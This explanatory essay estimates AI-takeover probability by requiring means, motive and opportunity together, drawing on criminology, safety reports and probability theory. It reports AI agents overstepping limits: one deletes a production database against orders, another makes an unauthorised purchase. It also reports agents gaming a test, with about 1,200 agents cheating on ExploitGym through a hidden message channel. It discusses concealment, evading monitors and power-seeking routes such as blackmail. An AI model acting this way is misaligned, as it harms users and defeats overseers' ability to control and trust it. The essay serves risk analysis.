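# Why an AI takeover needs means, motive and opportunity in one agent, and how far that lowers its probability

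## The argument and where it comes from

An AI takeover is an event in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future by their own actions and against the will of humans. None has happened, and researchers disagree widely about how likely one is. One argument about the probability is that a system would have to be able to take over, be disposed to try, and be in a position to succeed. It is called the "conjunction argument" because a conjunction is a claim that several things are all true. The probability that all these conditions hold can't be higher than the probability of any one of them. Someone who worries about AI because the systems are becoming very capable, or because they sometimes deceive their users, has considered only one of the conditions.

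Prosecutors and crime writers call the parts means, motive and opportunity. *Means* are the abilities and resources a takeover would require, given the opposition it would meet. *Motive* is any goal or disposition that would lead a system to attempt a takeover if it had the chance. *Opportunity* is a situation in which an attempt could succeed, including the system's access and permissions and any weak safeguards. A model that can write working attack software but runs on a sealed test machine has some of the means and hardly any opportunity. An obedient model with administrator rights over a company's servers has some opportunity but no motive.

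*Misalignment* is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It is much broader than a motive for takeover and includes harmless failures. Bengio (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describes a system that researchers rewarded for picking up a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always in the same place, and when it later appeared somewhere else, the system ignored it and went to the old spot.

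*Loss of control* means that AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Takeover is its active and most extreme form. Milder forms need not be disastrous. Bengio points out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

### Routine activity theory

Criminologists worked out a version of the argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1979 the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends*, the founding paper of routine activity theory. Crime in the United States had climbed through the 1960s and early 1970s even though incomes, schooling and employment had mostly improved, and theories that traced crime to deprivation had trouble explaining this. Cohen and Felson focused less on the criminal and argued that a burglary, a robbery or an assault needs a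 motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same place and time. The guardian can be a police officer or simply a neighbour who is at home in the afternoon.

The textbook chapter *Environmental Criminology* quotes the criminologist Martin Andresen as saying that a crime requires "the convergence in time and space of these three elements." Crime rates can therefore change while the number of would-be offenders stays the same. As more married women took jobs and more people lived alone, more homes stood empty during the day. As television sets and other durable goods became lighter, thieves could carry away more valuable items. Offenders came across unguarded targets more often, even if people were no more inclined to steal.

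This history supports the sceptic's point that a harmful disposition in an AI is not enough to cause harm. But Cohen and Felson were explaining a rise in crime, which they argued could happen without any change in motives if the conditions coincided more often. Anyone who applies their framework to AI has to consider how often the conditions will occur together, as well as how common each one is.

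The analogy with crime is loose in places. Cohen and Felson put inclination and ability together in the offender and divide opportunity between the target and the missing guardian, whereas the AI version lists ability separately. Criminologists also have many thousands of burglaries a year with which to check whether empty houses attract thieves. No AI takeover has happened, so the analogy gives the argument a structure but no numbers for estimating the probability.

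### How the list entered AI risk

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, started the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science on the most advanced general-purpose AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the first full edition, published in January 2025, and 96 experts contributed to it. That edition gives two requirements for the commonly discussed kinds of loss of control: AI systems must be much more capable than those of the time, and those capabilities must be used in ways that undermine human control. It adds that forecasts of capability are not enough to justify the worry without some reason to think that a system would use its capabilities that way.

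That edition also includes the system's surroundings, but as part of the first requirement. The capabilities a system needs depend on where people deploy it and what safeguards they put around it, so it needs greater capabilities when oversight is better.

A year later, the second edition treated the AI system's surroundings as a separate factor. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list three factors that would need to be present: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment, meaning that humans deploy the system where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to cause harm. These correspond to means, motive and opportunity. An AI system with access to cloud computing might set up new machines for itself or copy out its own weights (the numbers, learned in training, that define the model), while a customer service chatbot lacks those opportunities.

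Disagreements among experts can also be grouped by these three conditions. Bengio and colleagues attribute them to different expectations about capabilities, propensities and deployment, and the sceptics they cite tend to reject only one condition. Some argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, others that monitoring will detect and prevent dangerous behaviour. Anyone who thinks a takeover is likely has to defend all three conditions, since a sceptic needs only one to be missing.

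AI developers now reason in much the same way about harms short of a takeover. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers how likely AI models are to sabotage the organisations that rely on them. In its analysis, the likelihood depends on what the models can do and how people use them, how far they have dangerous goals, and how much monitoring and oversight they are under. According to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the company's August report goes further and expresses each of several kinds of misalignment risk as a product of three terms. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Cohen and Felson and multiplies three factors of this sort to produce a loss-of-control score.

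### The argument in five premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A takeover by an AI system's own actions needs means, motive and opportunity, each of them.
2. The same agent, or the same team of agents, must meet all three conditions at the same time.
3. So the probability of a takeover is the probability that all three conditions hold together, known as their joint probability.
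4. A joint probability cannot exceed the smallest of its parts.
5. It is usually much smaller than that.

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of means is 50%, that of motive 20% and that of opportunity 40%. Suppose also that the conditions are independent, so learning that one holds does not change the probability of another. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, an AI system has the means in 500. It also has a motive in 20% of those 500, or 100, and an opportunity in 40% of those 100, or 40. All three conditions therefore hold in 4% of futures (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4), whereas someone who considered only means would have estimated 50%.

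Premise 4 is mathematics. Every future in which all three conditions hold is also a future in which motive holds, so the futures with all three cannot outnumber the 200 with a motive. In symbols:

P(means and motive and opportunity) ≤ min{P(means), P(motive), P(opportunity)}

The rules of probability alone therefore cap the joint probability in the example at 20%, however the conditions relate to one another.

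Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2, with a correction that favours the sceptic. The joint probability of means, motive and opportunity is a ceiling on the probability of takeover, because conditions can all be necessary without being sufficient. A system might have the abilities, the goal and an opportunity and still fail, since an opportunity is only a situation in which an attempt *could* succeed.

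Premise 5 is much shakier. In the example, it accounts for the whole drop from 20% to 4%, and that drop depends on independence. If all 200 futures with a motive also had means and opportunity, the answer would be 20%. Some overlap of this kind is likely. Bengio observes that competition can lead companies and countries to accept larger risks to stay ahead. The same pressure may lead a developer to build a more capable system, check its goals less carefully and give it wider access.

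Motive may also depend directly on the other conditions. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats takeover-seeking as a rational choice, which an AI system makes only if its overall incentives favour it. His example is an agent that has to get coffee within five minutes. If it cannot take over the world in that time, taking over would not help it get the coffee, so it lacks that incentive. How far ahead a system's goals must extend to create this incentive depends on how fast it could seize power and use it. A change in means could therefore give a system a motive it lacked before, even if its goals stayed the same.

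Premise 2 is harder to apply to AI than to burglary because it is less clear who the offender is. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and copies, different AI systems and people can all work together. One member of such a team might have the access and another the skill, and the motive might even come from a human. Bengio warns that, without adequate safeguards, a single motivated person with a sufficiently capable system may be able to cede control to it by instructing it to resist interference and ignore later requests. The more loosely connected a team can be and still count as one agent, the less premise 2 rules out. The premise's clause about time is also weaker than it sounds, because a system with a lasting goal can wait for an opportunity.

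Premise 1 looks the hardest to deny, partly because a takeover is defined as something AI systems bring about by their own actions. This definition excludes passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand decisions to AI systems and stop checking them, and harm done by people using obedient AI systems. Either could end in catastrophe, and the argument puts no upper bound on the probability of either.

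It is also debatable whether means and opportunity are separate conditions. A system good enough at hacking or persuasion could make its own opportunities. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* has two requirements and the 2026 edition has three, which shows how easily safeguards can be moved from one heading to another. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of means at 50% after allowing for the safeguards a system would face, then multiplies by 40% because those safeguards might hold. This counts the safeguards twice, so the product is too low.

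## What counts as means, motive and opportunity

None of the three conditions can be judged entirely on its own. For example, whether a locked door removes a burglar's opportunity depends on whether he can pick the lock, which is part of his means. Exact definitions show where the conditions depend on each other, which the everyday words obscure, but they don't remove the dependence.

### Means

The definition of means includes the opposition a takeover would meet because, as Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, whether an AI system succeeds in gaining power depends on both its absolute capability and the strength of the constraints and opposition it faces. He cites the engineer Eric Drexler's distinction between supercapabilities and superpowers. A supercapability is an ability far beyond the human level. A superpower is a decisive advantage over everyone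 else, which a system loses once its rivals have the same ability.

Whether an AI system has the means for a takeover depends partly on how well others can defend themselves, so Carlsmith measures hacking skill against the cyber defences of the time. A system that finds software flaws faster than any team of human experts might be able to break into almost any bank, power company or army that still relies on human programmers to find them. The same system may lack the means for a takeover if the defenders have spent a year using an equally skilled system to find and repair flaws in their own software. Carlsmith expects the world that powerful AI systems enter to be much better at detecting and resisting them than the world of 2021, partly because the defenders will have AI too. A misaligned system might also have to compete with other misaligned systems, or might cooperate with them.

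A capability test measures something closer to a supercapability than to the means for a takeover. An AI's score can rise while its means stay the same, or even shrink, if defences improve faster.

Carlsmith lists eleven mechanisms that could help a system gain power, and gives reasons why many of them might be hard to use. A system could steal money, invest it or earn it by selling services, but its gains would depend on its starting position and its competitors. Computing power would let it run more copies of itself or train new systems, but other buyers may want the same chips, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars. The system could obtain human labour through payment, promises, persuasion or blackmail, and would need less of it if factories, laboratories and weapons were already automated. Secrecy would help it avoid resistance, and it might hide behind a shell company or impersonate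 people, though a large laboratory is hard to hide. The other mechanisms are hacking, social influence, improving its own capabilities, developing new technology, coordination among copies, and destructive capacity, such as biological weapons or armed drones.

No system would need all eleven. Some can be exchanged for others (money can buy computing power, for example), and Carlsmith thinks a system could gain much of its power peacefully by selling things people want. But even a system that beats the best human at many tasks may lack the means. Its opponents would be governments and companies, which are far more capable than any individual and would have the best available technology, possibly including AI systems that still work for them.

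Means are therefore broader than "capabilities" as many AI researchers use the word. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) defines a capability as what a system can do under ideal conditions, when someone has drawn out its best performance and supplied enough resources. In a takeover, the system would have to find those resources itself while people tried to stop it.

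### Motive

In ordinary speech, "motive" can mean a final goal, something a system pursues as an end in itself. It can also mean a disposition, which is a pattern in how the system would behave across many situations, or a reason to act in its current situation.

One of Carlsmith's thought experiments shows how an agent can have a motive to seize power without an opportunity. Scientists breed chimpanzees that are much cleverer than humans and keep them locked in a laboratory, where the chimps design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment. The chimps' final goals are harmless, but they don't value helping humans for its own sake and would seize power if that brought them more food and entertainment. As long as they are locked in and cooperation is the best way to get what they want, they have no reason to try, and their keepers would see only good behaviour.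 They still have a motive on the definition used here, because the test is what they would do if they had the chance.

A system can have a motive for takeover without hating humans or having a final goal of ruling them. Carlsmith notes that harming people could be useful to a system because they threaten its plans or compete with it for resources. A hostile goal that the system would never act on does not count as a motive. Developers might also remove a system's tendency to hurt people directly but leave it willing to gain power in other ways, in which case it would have a motive for only some routes to takeover.

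According to Bengio and colleagues, a person might supply the motive by directing an AI system to undermine human control. The person might act out of malice, believe that humans should have less control over AI, or be so attached to the system that they want to free it from its restrictions. A system that would follow such an instruction has a motive once it receives one, even though it is doing exactly what its user intends.

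A common objection is that computers don't want anything, so they can't have motives. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity would have the means to do so. It disputes the motive, questioning whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences.

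The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to argue in a similar way. In a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers describes his former objections as mostly "layer-1 arguments", which occur to people when they first think about a subject and already have well-known replies.

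Gowers now puts the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%". Cheung explains in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* that this figure depends on Gowers's definition of a want, which is only "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims" and involves no felt urge. People use the word this way when they say that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in. A model trained with rewards becomes very good at getting them, so in this sense it wants the reward.

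That is a good reply to the objection. If a system keeps working towards a result and finds ways around whatever is in its path, the people in its path face the same danger whether or not it feels anything. But the reply succeeds by making wants very common, and so the near-certainty that AI has them adds little to the probability of takeover. Cheung writes Gowers's estimate of the extinction risk as a product:

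P(doom) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | K, W)

Here W stands for AI having wants of any kind, K for its wanting humanity dead, and A for its being able to cause that. The vertical bar means "given", so P(K | W) is the probability that AI wants humanity dead, given that it has wants. Setting P(W) close to 1 doesn't change the other two factors, and nearly all the disagreement about motive is about P(K | W). A system that wants a high score on a test may have no use for control over humanity's future. K is also narrower than a motive for takeover, since a system could take control and leave people alive.

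### Opportunity

Stix and colleagues give the most detailed account of opportunity, although they write about loss of control in general. They separate a system's "intrinsic" factors, which are its capabilities and propensities, from "extrinsic" factors, which depend on the people who deploy it. The extrinsic factors are:

- The *deployment context* is the combination of what people use the system for and where. A system that transcribes old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps the same army select targets.
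- *Affordances* are the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world, such as internet access, an email account or the ability to run code.
- *Permissions* are the actions that a system has authorisation to take through those channels. It might have access to a social media site and be able to read posts, but not to publish them.

Affordances and permissions are of little use without each other. A system with permission to publish posts can't publish them without access to the site.

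Stix and colleagues concentrate on these factors because they find capabilities and propensities hard to act on. Researchers don't agree on which ones a system would need in order to cause a loss of control. Even when they agree on a capability, they may disagree about its components, such as whether a system that survives and adapts on its own would have to be able to copy itself. No one knows what level of a capability is dangerous, and developers measure it differently. In 2025 one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, whereas Google DeepMind's was based on how much AI had sped up AI development. Combinations of capabilities make the problem harder. But an employer can decide today that an agent which sorts invoices doesn't need an email account, without settling any of these questions.

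This is a sound reason to start with permissions when trying to reduce the risk, but a weaker one when estimating it, because a restriction removes an opportunity only if the system can't get around it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that future systems may persuade people to grant them more access or find ways past the restrictions. They also expect competition to make broad access increasingly attractive to companies and governments.

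Restrictions on an AI's permissions limit its opportunity when something outside the system enforces them. An instruction restrains only a system that is disposed to follow it, so it belongs under motive. In one reported case, a coding agent deleted a company's entire production database after its user had told it not to make any changes. The agent lacked authorisation but still had the opportunity, because no technical barrier stopped it.

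Deployment context needs care too, because it mixes the chance of harm with its size. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, the military and AI research among the high-stakes contexts, but they point out that malfunctions there are more damaging, not necessarily more likely. Control of a power grid would give an AI system leverage in a takeover, but a system that runs a grid under close supervision may have less opportunity than one that does office work with no supervision.

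That supervision corresponds to Cohen and Felson's capable guardian. The Playbook covers most of it separately, among its technical safeguards, but a full account of opportunity has to include it. A full account also has to include opportunities that arise before anyone deploys the system. Carlsmith calls it "unintentional deployment" when a system breaks out of its training or testing environment and gains influence in the world without anyone meaning to release it.

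### Where the conditions overlap

Suppose an AI system persuades a security guard to connect it to the internet. Persuasion is an ability, and Bengio and colleagues list it among the capabilities relevant to loss of control. The internet connection is an affordance, so it is part of the opportunity. The system has used its means to create an opportunity, and someone who studied only its initial permissions would have missed this possibility.

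Concealment is just as hard to classify. Bengio and colleagues list deception and evading oversight as capabilities, and Carlsmith includes secrecy among his mechanisms for gaining power. But whether a system stays hidden also depends on how closely people are watching, which is part of its surroundings.

Motive also overlaps with opportunity, at least as researchers measure it. Stix and colleagues define a propensity as what a system tends to do in real deployment conditions, with the usual prompts and safety mechanisms. By that definition, Carlsmith's chimps have no propensity to seize power as long as the laboratory stays locked. A forecaster who assigned them a low probability of motive for that reason, and then a low probability of opportunity because of the lock, would have counted the lock twice.

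These overlaps can distort an estimate in either direction. Suppose an AI system certainly has a motive and would succeed in 50% of possible futures if nobody monitored it. If monitoring would stop it in 80% of those futures, the correct probability of success is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

One forecaster puts the probability of means at 10%, reasoning that a system that can't evade monitoring lacks the means. She then puts the probability of opportunity at 20% because the monitoring is good. She multiplies the two to get 2%, which is a fifth of the correct figure because she has counted the monitoring twice.

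A colleague of hers leaves monitoring out of means because he considers it part of the system's surroundings, and out of opportunity because he considers evading it a skill. He puts means at 50% and, because the system has broad permissions, opportunity at 100%. His answer is 50%, which is five times too high. This mistake is easy to make in practice, because someone who estimated means from capability tests and opportunity from a list of permissions would never consider monitoring.

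One way to avoid both errors is to assess the means first, by comparing the system's abilities and resources with the defences of the wider world, such as armies, police forces and other AI systems. The forecaster then estimates how likely a system with those means would be to find or create a chance to succeed, given the safeguards around it. The system's skill at persuasion counts under means, and the guard's resistance to persuasion counts only under opportunity. Other divisions would work equally well, provided that each obstacle is counted exactly once.

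### Small acts and takeovers

An AI can have means, motive and opportunity to different degrees, and how much of each it needs depends on the act. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of AI systems escaping human control, 12 of them detailed enough to estimate the economic damage. They use the results to distinguish three degrees of severity. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is easy to stop. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, with extinction as the main example. They draw the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from the US government's threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

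Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four ended in extinction. None of the scenarios was a deviation, but all the real incidents that Stix and colleagues describe were deviations. One was the deletion of the database. In another, a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, and it bought something without the user's consent.

The scale measures damage, which is not quite the same as takeover. A war that an AI system started by mistake could cost trillions of dollars without giving any AI system control. The scale still shows how far apart the thresholds for means, motive and opportunity are between deleting a database and taking over the world. The agent that deleted the database needed ordinary programming skill, a failure to follow one instruction, and write access to one company's data. A system that took over the world would need the resources to defeat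 or outmanoeuvre governments, a disposition that persisted once people began to resist, and a situation in which people's attempts to correct it failed.

Carlsmith's argument includes a gap of this kind. One of his premises is that AI systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. A separate premise, with its own probability, is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. He thinks AI systems could steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale and still be contained. Such incidents might prompt product recalls, new laws or even bans, which would make the next attempt harder.

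Gowers's evidence for wants concerns an act much less serious than a takeover. According to Cheung's account of what became known as the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym in July 2026. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had trained the agents to be very persistent, and those with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. One agent noticed that others were using the same store of software packages and realised it could send messages through the names of items in the store. About 1,200 agents eventually joined the message board that grew out of this, and within hours they could produce the answer to any task.

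The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can pursue an aim against their developer's wishes and can organise themselves to do it. It should convince anyone who doubted that AI systems could have aims at all. But the agents' aim was to pass a test, and their cheating does not establish that any of them would have tried to take lasting control from humans, or that they could have kept it.

Small acts of early misbehaviour are still important evidence about how well developers' methods for aligning AI systems work, according to Carlsmith, who calls them "warning shots". A lack of warning shots would be less reassuring than it sounds, because a more capable system is better at predicting which attempts people would detect, and could hold back from those.

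The three probabilities also have to refer to the same act. A forecaster might estimate the probability of motive from how often agents cheat on tests, but the probabilities of means and opportunity from what a takeover would require. The product of all three would usually overstate the probability of a takeover, because many more systems are disposed to cheat on a test than to seize control of the world.

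## How to calculate the probability that all three hold

Once the probabilities of means, motive and opportunity all refer to a takeover by the same AI system, a forecaster must combine them. Multiplying them is safe only when the conditions are independent. The general method works for any relationship between the conditions, but it requires different probabilities from the ones people usually estimate.

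### The chain rule

The conditional probability P(B|A) is the probability of B given that A holds. Take 1,000 equally likely futures again, in which an AI system has the means for a takeover in 500, a motive in 200 and an opportunity in 400. Suppose that it has both means and motive in 150. The probability of motive given means is then 150 out of 500, or 30%, although the overall probability of motive is only 20%. In general:

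P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the probability that A and B both hold, which is P(A) × P(B|A). A third condition adds one more factor, the probability of C in the futures where A and B already hold:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

This is the chain rule, which is true however the conditions affect one another. If the system has an opportunity in 90 of the 150 futures with means and motive, the last factor is 60%, and the joint probability is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 9%. Counting gives the same answer, since all three conditions hold in 90 futures out of 1,000. Multiplying the three overall probabilities instead gives 4%, less than half the correct figure.

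The order of the conditions doesn't affect the result, so a forecaster can choose whichever order makes the conditional probabilities easiest to judge. Suppose the system has an opportunity in 100 of the 200 futures with a motive, and has the means in 90 of those 100. The calculation starting from motive is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9, which is again 9%.

Swapping the conditions on either side of the vertical bar can change the probability. In this example, the probability of motive given means is 30%, but the probability of means given motive is 150 out of 200, or 75%. Finding that most misaligned systems were highly capable would therefore not show that most highly capable systems were misaligned.

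The rule also covers attempts that fail. The probability of a takeover is the joint probability multiplied by the probability that a takeover follows when all three conditions hold. If a takeover follows in half of those cases, the 9% becomes 4.5%.

### When multiplying is right

For two independent conditions, P(B|A) = P(B). For three, P(C|A and B) must also equal P(C). The chain rule then reduces to the product of the separate probabilities:

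P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B) × P(C)

Engineers have long known that this simpler formula can go wrong. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of an explosion in a closed space, where both fuel vapour and a spark must be present. If the fuel leak and the spark have unrelated causes, a safety engineer can multiply their probabilities. But one hard impact might both crack a fuel line and short a circuit, and then the product is lower than the true probability of an explosion.

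Ferson and colleagues list many other common causes of failure, including fire, flooding, vibration and a shared repair history. They note that in engineering practice such causes often account for more of the risk than random faults in individual parts. Even components designed to work independently may fail together in a fire.

AI systems can share causes of failure too. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of AI agents on 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. Suppose each agent failed on 10% of missions. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1%, but with a 90% overlap both would fail on about 9.5%.

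Replacing one of the two agents with a different model made them significantly less likely to fail together, but choosing a model from another company did not reduce joint failures significantly further. These were failures at ordinary tasks, so they are not direct evidence about takeover. They do show that when one AI system is supposed to catch another's mistakes, multiplying their failure rates to estimate the chance that both fail can be wrong by a large factor.

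### Upper and lower limits

A forecaster who knows nothing about how the conditions are related can still put limits on the joint probability. These are the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − 2) ≤ P(A and B and C) ≤ min{P(A), P(B), P(C)}

The upper bound is the cap from premise 4 of the conjunction argument. The lower bound comes from counting the futures in which at least one condition is missing. Suppose the probabilities of means, motive and opportunity are 90%, 80% and 95%. Out of 1,000 futures, means are missing from 100, motive from 200 and opportunity from 50. At most 350 futures lack a condition, which happens if no future lacks more than one. So all three conditions hold in at least 650 futures, or 65%, which is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.95 − 2.

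Suppose the probabilities of means, motive and opportunity are 50%, 20% and 40%. Their sum minus 2 is negative, so the lower bound on the probability that all three hold is 0. The upper bound is the smallest of the three, 20%. The joint probability is 20% if the system has a motive only in futures where it also has means and opportunity. It is 0 if the 20% of futures with a motive all fall within the 50% without the means. If the three are independent, it is 4%, but the estimates alone give no reason to prefer 4% to 1% or 15%.

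According to Ferson and colleagues, George Boole knew in 1854 at least the bounds on the probability that two events both hold. In 1935 the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved that these bounds are the tightest possible without information about how the events are related.

The assumption of independence matters most when the separate probabilities are small. At 90%, 80% and 95%, the joint probability must lie between 65% and 80%, and the product is 68%, so multiplying gives roughly the right answer. If each condition has a probability of 1%, the product is one in a million, but the joint probability could be as high as one in a hundred. Multiplying could then give an answer that is too low by a factor of 10,000, even if all three estimates are exactly right.

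Knowing only whether earlier conditions make later ones more or less likely narrows the range. If each condition is at least as likely when the earlier ones hold as it is overall, no factor in the chain rule is smaller than the matching overall probability, so the joint probability lies between the product of the overall probabilities and the upper bound. In the example, that is 4% to 20%. If each condition is no more likely when the earlier ones hold than it is overall, the joint probability in the example is between 0 and 4%.

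Checking the conditions two at a time can't establish whether all three occur together more or less often than they would if they were independent. Suppose that, out of 1,000 possible futures, a system has only means and motive in 200, only means and opportunity in 200, only motive and opportunity in 200, and none of the three in 400. Each condition has a probability of 40%, which rises to 50% when either of the others holds. Every pair is therefore positively dependent, but all three conditions never hold in the same future.

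Good safety practice could produce this pattern. Developers might lock down capable systems that have dangerous goals, give wide access to capable systems that don't, and barely guard systems that are too weak to be dangerous. Someone who compared only two conditions at a time would find a worrying association in each of the three pairs, even though no system could take over.

### A common cause

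A single fact about the world can make all three conditions more likely. Suppose there is a 20% probability that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) is hard and that companies deploy AI hastily. If so, each condition has an 80% chance of holding. Otherwise, each has a 10% chance. Suppose also that the conditions are independent of one another in each case.

The overall probability of each condition is a weighted average of its probabilities in the two kinds of world:

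0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

A forecaster could correctly estimate each condition at 24%, multiply the three figures and arrive at 1.4%. The correct method is to multiply within each kind of world first and then take the weighted average:

0.2 × (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) + 0.8 × (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.1024 + 0.0008 = 0.1032

The joint probability is 10.3%, more than seven times the product. It is still below the upper bound of 24%.

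The chain rule gives the same answer one step at a time. Discovering that an AI system has the means for a takeover raises the probability of the hasty world from 20% to about 67%, because means are much more common there. The probability of motive therefore rises from 24% to 56.7%. Discovering a motive as well raises the probability of the hasty world to about 94%, and the probability of opportunity to 75.9%. The joint probability is 0.24 × 0.567 × 0.759, or 10.3%. In this example, each condition makes the others more likely because it is evidence of the hasty world, not because it causes them.

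About 99% of the joint probability comes from the hasty world, so a safeguard has to work there to reduce the risk much. Halving the chance of an opportunity in the hasty world, from 80% to 40%, cuts the joint probability from 10.3% to 5.2%, while halving it in the other world, from 10% to 5%, makes almost no difference. A safeguard that only careful companies adopt might look effective in a survey of the whole industry yet hardly reduce the risk of takeover.

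For two failures with fixed individual probabilities, a common cause raises the probability that both happen but lowers the probability that at least one does. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) includes a calculation for two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both steps fail 0.25% of the time and at least one fails 9.75% of the time. With the correlation measured in the paper, the probability that both fail rises to about 1.67%, and the probability that at least one fails drops to about 8.33%.

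The same happens in the takeover example. If the three conditions were independent, with a probability of 24% each, at least one would hold in 56% of futures. With the common cause, at least one holds in only 42%. The common cause raises both the probability that all three hold and the probability that none does.

### Negative dependence

Dependence can also favour the sceptic. Suppose that means and motive are independent, with probabilities of 50% and 20%, and that the overall probability of opportunity is 40%. Suppose also that people usually notice when a system is misaligned and then restrict its access, so that its chance of an opportunity falls to 10% if it has a motive, whether or not it has the means. The joint probability becomes:

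0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

This is 1%, a quarter of the 4% that independence gives.

The overall probability of opportunity can stay at 40% even if the system rarely has an opportunity when it has a motive. If it has a motive in 200 of 1,000 futures and an opportunity in only 20 of those, it could still have an opportunity in 380 of the other 800, which makes 400 in total. A survey of how much access companies give their AI systems would therefore find the same 40% whether or not the companies were good at spotting the dangerous systems.

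The benefit depends on whether people notice misalignment in systems that also have the means. Suppose the system still has an opportunity in only 20 of the 200 futures in which it has a motive, but more capable systems are better at hiding their motives. In the extreme case, all 20 are among the 100 futures in which the system also has the means. Opportunity given means and motive is then 20%, and the joint probability is 2%, twice as high as before. Detection still works in 90% of the futures with a motive, but it fails more often in those where failure could lead to a takeover, so the last factor in the chain rule has to be conditional on both means and motive.

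### Uncertainty about the inputs

Forecasters are rarely sure of the probabilities they multiply, and their doubts about those probabilities can be related even if the conditions are independent. For example, a forecaster might find two accounts of AI development equally convincing. The three conditions are independent in both accounts, but each has a 50% chance in the pessimistic account and a 10% chance in the optimistic one.

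Her average estimate for each condition is 30%, and multiplying the three averages gives 2.7%. But the joint probability is 12.5% if the pessimistic account is right and 0.1% if the optimistic one is. She should give the average of those two figures, 6.3%.

The calculation has the same form as the one for a common cause. In this case the common cause is whichever account is correct, and it does not matter whether the answer is still open or is already a fact that nobody has discovered. For two uncertain inputs, X and Y, the general formula is:

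E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

E is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two inputs tend to be high together and low together. For any two of the forecaster's inputs, the product of the expected values is 0.09 and the covariance is 0.04, so the expected product is 0.13. With three inputs that all rise and fall together, the expected product is also higher than the product of the expected values.

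If her doubts about the three inputs were unrelated, 2.7% would be correct. If a high value for one input went with a low value for another, the expected product of those two would be only 0.05. This could happen if she thought the discoveries most likely to make AI systems powerful would also make their goals easier to check.

Risk analysts call this kind of relationship a "state-of-knowledge correlation". Deng (2018) observes that calculating from average inputs gives roughly the same answer as averaging the results of a simulation that leaves the correlation out. If the two methods agree, that is therefore no evidence that the answer is right, since both may have left out the correlation.

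Analysts in other fields often ignore dependence between inputs. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, writes that analysts very commonly assume independence and rarely scrutinize that assumption, and that relationships between inputs are even harder to justify than the inputs themselves. Inputs may be related because they come from the same data, the same experts or the same physical mechanism. For instance, a medical treatment's benefits and side effects may have a shared biological cause. In Iskandar's worked example, analyses that ignored or simplified such relationships gave too narrow a range of plausible results.

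A forecaster who can't settle on single numbers can use ranges. Suppose she puts means at 40–60%, motive at 10–30% and opportunity at 30–50%. If the three conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is between 1.2% and 9%. Without any assumption about dependence, it is between 0 and 30%. The upper limit is the top of her range for motive, the least likely condition, so it is only as reliable as that estimate.

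### From limits to an estimate

The upper limit is the firmest part of the conjunction argument because it holds however the conditions are related. If good evidence showed that the probability of motive was at most 1%, the probability that all three conditions hold would also be at most 1%, even if means and opportunity were certain.

Unless one condition has such a low estimate, the joint probability depends mostly on the conditional probabilities. Each cell of the table below gives the joint probability when the overall probabilities of means, motive and opportunity are 50%, 20% and 40%.

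| Motive given means | Opportunity given both: 10% | Opportunity given both: 40% | Opportunity given both: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 2% | 4% |
| 20% | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 40% | 2% | 8% | 16% |

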